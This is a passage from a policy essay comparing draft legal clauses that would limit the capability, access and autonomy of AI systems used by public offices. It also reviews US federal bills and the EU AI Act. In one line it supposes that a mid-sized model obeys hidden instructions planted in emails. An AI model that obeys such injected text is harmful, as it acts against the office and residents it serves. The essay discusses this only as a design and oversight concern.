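With a fixed table, the office knows which systems it may use before it buys one, and an inspector can compare the invoice with the table. But a town that receives mail in six languages might find that no Tier 1 program sorts it well enough. The table would still prohibit a mid-sized model there, even one that can only attach labels. It would also let another office give a Tier 2 model access to every resident's file.

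The list of Tier 2 models would cause constant trouble. If the regulator included every model below a fixed test score, new mid-sized models would soon exceed it and providers would withdraw the older ones, so the office might eventually find no model on sale that it could lawfully use. If the regulator instead excluded the strongest tenth of models on the market, there would always be permitted models, but they would become more capable every year whether or not the mail became harder.

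(c) A default with written exceptions:

> A deployer shall use a Tier 1 or 2 system unless the deployer first records which of these systems it tested, why they were not good enough or safe enough, and when, within twelve months, it will repeat the comparison.

The office could use the mid-sized model without paperwork. To use the frontier agent, it would have to record its test results. These would not justify using the agent at a threshold of 80%, but they might if the mid-sized model obeyed hidden instructions in emails much more often than the agent did. The clause therefore allows for evidence that the weaker system is less safe.

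An outdated boundary between tiers would do less damage under this clause than under clause (b), because a deployer would have to do some paperwork instead of losing a useful system. The clause also takes less work than justifying every task. If the city's staff use an assistant for 300 tasks and only 20 need a Tier 3 model, justifying those 20 at ten hours each takes 200 hours, compared with 3,000 for all 300.

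Its weakness is that deployers might copy the same reason into every file. As with the similar record that CIPL recommends for personal data, an inspector can easily verify that the record exists and predates the purchase. To judge whether the reason is sound, the inspector would have to repeat some of the tests. Publishing the exceptions would help, because people could point to other cities that manage with the mid-sized model as counterexamples.

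(d) Limits on access and autonomy only:

> An AI system shall not open a file, send a message, change or delete a record, or connect to an outside network unless the deployer has listed that action for the task.

The office could keep the frontier model for drafting but would have to switch off its permission to send. An inspector could compare the list with the system's settings and logs, as in the HIPAA case about the hospital guards. Sending and deleting will mean much the same in five years, so this clause would go out of date slowly. It would also let the office choose whichever model is safer.

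But a deployer could list every action, so the regulator would need the power to reject a list, or would have to set some limits itself, such as requiring human approval before any deletion. The clause also doesn't help much when the task itself needs broad access, as managing the city's network does.

(e) An internal rule:

> Staff may use only AI systems in the approved catalog. Accounts start with the mid-sized model. The security officer may grant access to the frontier agent for up to 90 days.

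The office could build this rule into its software. The purchasing system would reject orders for products outside the catalog, and access to the agent would end automatically after 90 days unless the security officer renewed it. Staff would not have to interpret "necessary". If the mid-sized model proved unsafe, the office could replace it the same day.

However, nobody outside the office could enforce the rule, and a director who wanted the agent could overrule the security officer. An outside body could partly solve this by imposing the rule. The payment card standard, for example, is a private rule that shops cannot waive for themselves. Similarly, a cyber insurer, or a state agency that funds the city's software, could require an approved catalog in its contract and send an assessor to check it.

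The table compares the five clauses.

| Clause | Does the office know in advance what it may do? | Can an outsider check? | How soon does it age? | If the weaker system is less safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) General duty | Only in obvious cases | Only by repeating the tests | The wording lasts, but the answer changes with new models | Requires the weaker system unless "adequately" includes safety |
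| (b) Table of tiers | Yes | Yes, from invoices and logs | Possibly within months | Prohibits a stronger system above the permitted tier |
| (c) Default with exceptions | Mostly | Easily for the record, less easily for its reasons | The tiers age quickly, at a lower cost | Allows the stronger system with evidence |
| (d) Access and autonomy | Yes | Yes, from settings and logs | Slowly | Allows the stronger system |
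| (e) Internal rule | Yes | Only by agreement | As fast as the office neglects it | Management decides |

Clause (d) is the best candidate for a general law, because inspectors can check it and its benefit does not depend on weaker models being safer. Clause (c) could supplement it for systems that need dangerous permissions, such as control of a network, where the model's capability matters most. This judgment rests on the privacy record and the tests of AI systems, since no legislature has tried either clause.

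### Provider or deployer

All five drafts bind the deployer. LawAI advises lawmakers to identify the harm precisely and then find the actor best placed to prevent it. For surplus permissions, that is usually the organization that grants them. The deployer also knows the task.

The provider is better placed to remove dangerous abilities from the model itself. But a duty to do so would affect every customer, including companies that use a model's hacking skills to find flaws in their own software. LawAI warns that restrictions on offensive capabilities may also weaken useful ones.

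The provider could instead have a duty to support deployers. This could require it to offer smaller models separately, deliver agents with their tools switched off, identify the model version behind each answer, and tell customers before changing that version. The provider could also have to share its tests for dangerous abilities, which few city offices could repeat. Without such a duty, deployers would have to negotiate for this help, as controllers do under Article 25 of the GDPR.

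Small deployers may also need help with their part. If 500 cities each spent 20 hours marking emails to test the same three products, they would spend 10,000 hours in total. A public purchasing agency could instead test the products once on mail from several cities and publish the results. Each city would still have to check a sample of its own mail, because its residents might write in a language missing from the agency's sample, such as Portuguese.

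### The American bills and the AI Act

The American proposals of late 2026 place their duties almost entirely on developers. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted in June that the draft behind the FRONTIER Act did not directly cover most deployers. The July bill requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to hire an outside auditor each year. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These provisions would not stop a city from using a frontier agent to sort mail.

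*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. As described there, both bills concern whether a model is safe enough to release, and neither addresses whether a customer's task needs it.

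The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting capability. Hashim and colleagues report that under the draft, CAISI, a federal AI body, could require developers to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain specified levels of human oversight. The bounds would slow the development of stronger models for everybody, whereas capability minimization would leave those models on the market and restrict who could use them and for what. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

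None of the three would override stronger state laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act call it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office. A state could therefore add a duty for deployers. Some state may already have a little-noticed provision of this kind, since LawAI counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law.

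The federal bills could make such a state duty easier to write. The July text of the FRONTIER Act calls for large developers to assess whether each model has an ability that could pose a catastrophic risk. If developers had to publish the results, a state could define Tier 3 in clause (c) as the models with such an ability. The city office would not have to measure general capability, and the tier would depend on a model's danger instead of its size. However, developers would choose their own risk thresholds under that text, so a developer could set them high to spare its customers paperwork.

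The European Union's AI Act imposes no general duty to choose a less capable system either. Deployers of high-risk systems, such as software that assesses claims for public benefits, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the resulting duties fall on the provider.

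It does apply a necessity test to one use of AI. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only where this is "strictly necessary" for listed aims, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. They generally need prior permission from a court or an independent authority, which must also consider how long, where and on whom they will use it. Although the law sets a standard rather than a fixed list, the police therefore learn whether a use is allowed before they act. Prior review is practical for a small number of serious cases, but no authority could examine every office's choice of mail software. The test also concerns whether and how widely the police may use facial recognition, so it would not stop them from buying the most capable system available.
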